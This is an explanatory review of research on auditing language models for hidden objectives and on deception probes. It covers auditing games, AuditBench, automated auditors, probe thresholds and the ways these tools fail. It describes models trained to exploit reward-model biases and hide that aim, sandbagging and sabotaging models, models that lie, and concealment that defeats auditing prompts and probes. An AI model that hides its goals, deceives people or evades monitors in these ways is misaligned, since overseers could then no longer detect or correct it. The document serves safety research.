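In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a hidden aim deliberately given to a model. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to write whatever it believed reward models rate highly, whether or not that helped the user. Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model.

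*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. One bias, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on most of the biases and to hide its aim. In the third, they trained it to withstand questions designed to expose that aim. The model also acted on biases left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than the individual biases it was trained to act on.

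Someone reading a single answer would have little reason to suspect any of this. In the replication, the model added film recommendations, encouraged people to vote and wrote numbers with needless decimal places, all of which could pass for quirks of style.

Three of the teams had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations, $a$, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

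$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the patterns (called *features*), and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

Two of these methods had advantages that a real audit might lack. The autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. The training data also described the biases outright, but if a model picked up an aim during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

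An auditor without access to a model's weights or training data can still use unusual prompts, such as asking the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, or to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues reported that 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person texts revealed something about the biases. If samples are independent, an auditor would have a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing sample from 100 user messages and a 91% chance from 20 third-person texts, but would still have to recognise it.

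Better concealment can defeat these prompts. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3, both techniques revealed the aim before the last stage of training but almost never afterwards, even though that stage did not include either one. One feature inside the model still became active where the model acted on its biases, such as at a needless decimal place. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped an audit team.

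### Automated auditors and newer benchmarks

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. Given chat, training-data search and interpretability tools, it found the original model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

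*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
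|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. Tools that looked inside raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations instead. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. No tool of any kind added more than about two percentage points on the hardest group of models.

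In one case, sparse autoencoders increased the agent's detection of a planted hostility to AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight, but two of the prompting tools each increased it to 15. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected results into its code. The autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

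These scores probably overstate the auditor's ability, because a real auditor has no answer key to show which of ten guesses is right. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. False accusations could be a serious problem when auditors simply ask a model whether it has a hidden aim. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked both the ordinary Llama 3.3 and the replica with the planted aim whether they had a hidden objective. Both said yes, so their answers didn't distinguish the two models.

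Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make self-reports more reliable. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single add-on that makes the copies describe what they have learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench's current figure for its own best tool is 58%, so the add-on's lead may be very small.

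On the replica with the planted aim, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases, up from two without it, but never the aim behind them. Two other models underperformed on purpose and had defeated ten earlier detection methods. The add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not underperform on purpose, a likelihood ratio of about two.

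Other new tools work well once the auditor knows where to look. *Diff Mining*, which finds words that fine-tuning has made a model more likely to use, found "chocolate". It also found the colour words in a bias planted in Spanish answers when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the researchers ranked features by comparing conversations that triggered a planted behaviour, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, with others that did not. The feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. An auditor who doesn't yet suspect the behaviour can't make that comparison.

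In a January 2026 test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were obscured in summaries and averages over about 2,100 conversations per model. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage, so the test is weak evidence about whether auditors can catch a careful saboteur.

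### How a deception probe works

The audits above look for an aim. A *deception probe* instead gives each answer a score for how much the model's activations resemble those of a lying model. Most are *linear probes*, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot z = \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here $z$ is usually the model's activations averaged over the answer. To find the weights $w$, researchers need examples of honesty and deception. One simple choice of $w$ is the average activations in the deceptive examples minus the average in the honest ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a pair of instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other a deceptive person. In both cases the model's statement begins "The blue whale is the...". Because the recorded words are identical,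 the probe can't use them to tell the two cases apart. It may still learn to recognise an instruction to deceive rather than a lie.

Researchers then run the probe on a model's answers to ordinary requests and set a threshold so that only 1% of those answers score above it. In use, the probe flags any answer that scores above the threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, instead of each answer's average score as the paper described. With the threshold corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

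The probe's likelihood ratio is still about 73, while the ratio for unaided people judging other people's lies is barely above 1. Among 1,000 outputs with 50 lies, such a probe would flag about 37 lies and ten honest outputs. Lies would make up 1.4% of the outputs it didn't flag, compared with 5% of all outputs before the review.

### Lies that the probes miss

Later tests used more varied lies. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) assembled Liars' Bench, which has 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), some of the models had instructions to convince the user of something false about themselves, such as that they were human. Others denied knowing a user's gender, which they had learned in training, or gave wrong answers to questions asked in a harmful context.

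Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on pairs of instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets at the usual threshold. One probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on false denials of dangerous knowledge, so it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie 88% of the time. A similar probe that read a different layer ranked these answers well but flagged none of the lies, because they all scored below its threshold. Al Zami and colleagues also set separate thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half the lies on any model.

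A probe can fail by learning a feature that only accompanied lying in its training examples, such as negation or writing style. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test in which true statements contradict the user's expectations and false ones match them, and many lie probes failed it. They may have been responding to the user's expectations, which would make them plausibility checks on the model's activations.

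Cooney and colleagues compared models prompted to lie with 13 models trained to lie. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Lies in response to a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
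| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the false alarm rate was still 1%, the figures of 0.52 and 0.65 correspond to detecting about 5% and 31% of the lies. The threshold was part of the problem, since the first detector's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. But that judge had an advantage, because the researchers had discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

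### Whether arranged lies resemble a model's own

Researchers set up nearly all of these lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples may differ from the deception that matters most, in which a model tries to make people believe something false to achieve a goal.

A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, which would be closer to a reflex than to deliberate deception. An opossum that plays dead similarly misleads predators without any idea of what they will think.

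A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

The prompt may instead change what the model believes. After Gemini read that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. If Gemini had come to treat the claim as true, it was not lying when it repeated it.

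This objection weakens the evidence from bad results as well as good ones. A probe that misses a conditioned reflex might still catch a calculated lie, and a probe that catches role-play might miss one. Audits have the same problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether tools that help find planted behaviours help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. The AuditBench paper adds that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to find.

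The detector worked on planted flaws but failed on the flawed programs in the RLHF experiment. This failure is some direct evidence of poor transfer, although the model may not have known that its programs were wrong, in which case there was no lie for the detector to find.

Researchers can instead aim for something simpler than strategic deception. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. This avoids guessing at motives, but researchers must still establish what the model believes, and they can also get the facts wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check one of the benchmark's sets of dangerous questions. For 34% of the answers labelled as lies, the second model disagreed with the answer the benchmark treated as correct.

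Researchers can also test whether a model holds a belief by observing behaviour that its training did not cover. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*, which suggests that it had learned the belief as well as the denial. On average, their best pair of models acted on the trained gender in 78% of such tests.

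This reply has a built-in limit, which Smith and colleagues had already pointed out. To prove that a test case is a lie, researchers must first detect the hidden belief by some other means, so their collection will leave out any lie that no available method can expose.

Training probes on more kinds of lie may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every domain did about as well in each as the best single-domain probe. But it had seen examples from all the domains, so the result is weaker evidence about a kind of lie that nobody has collected. Lies may also be easier to detect in more capable models. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable ones, but they tested this only on lies that the models were prompted to tell.

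Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other tools. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were lies, even the probe that caught about 31% of trained lies would flag 15 or 16 of them, along with about ten honest outputs if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. Those flags would be well worth investigating, but a pass would mean much less, because about 3.5% of the outputs that passed would still be lies.

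None of the models in that study had learned to evade the detectors. Developers could accidentally teach a model to evade them by penalising every answer that a probe flagged. Training might then change the activations that the probe reads without stopping the lies, much as Google's accidental penalty removed mentions of shortcuts more effectively than it removed the shortcuts themselves.
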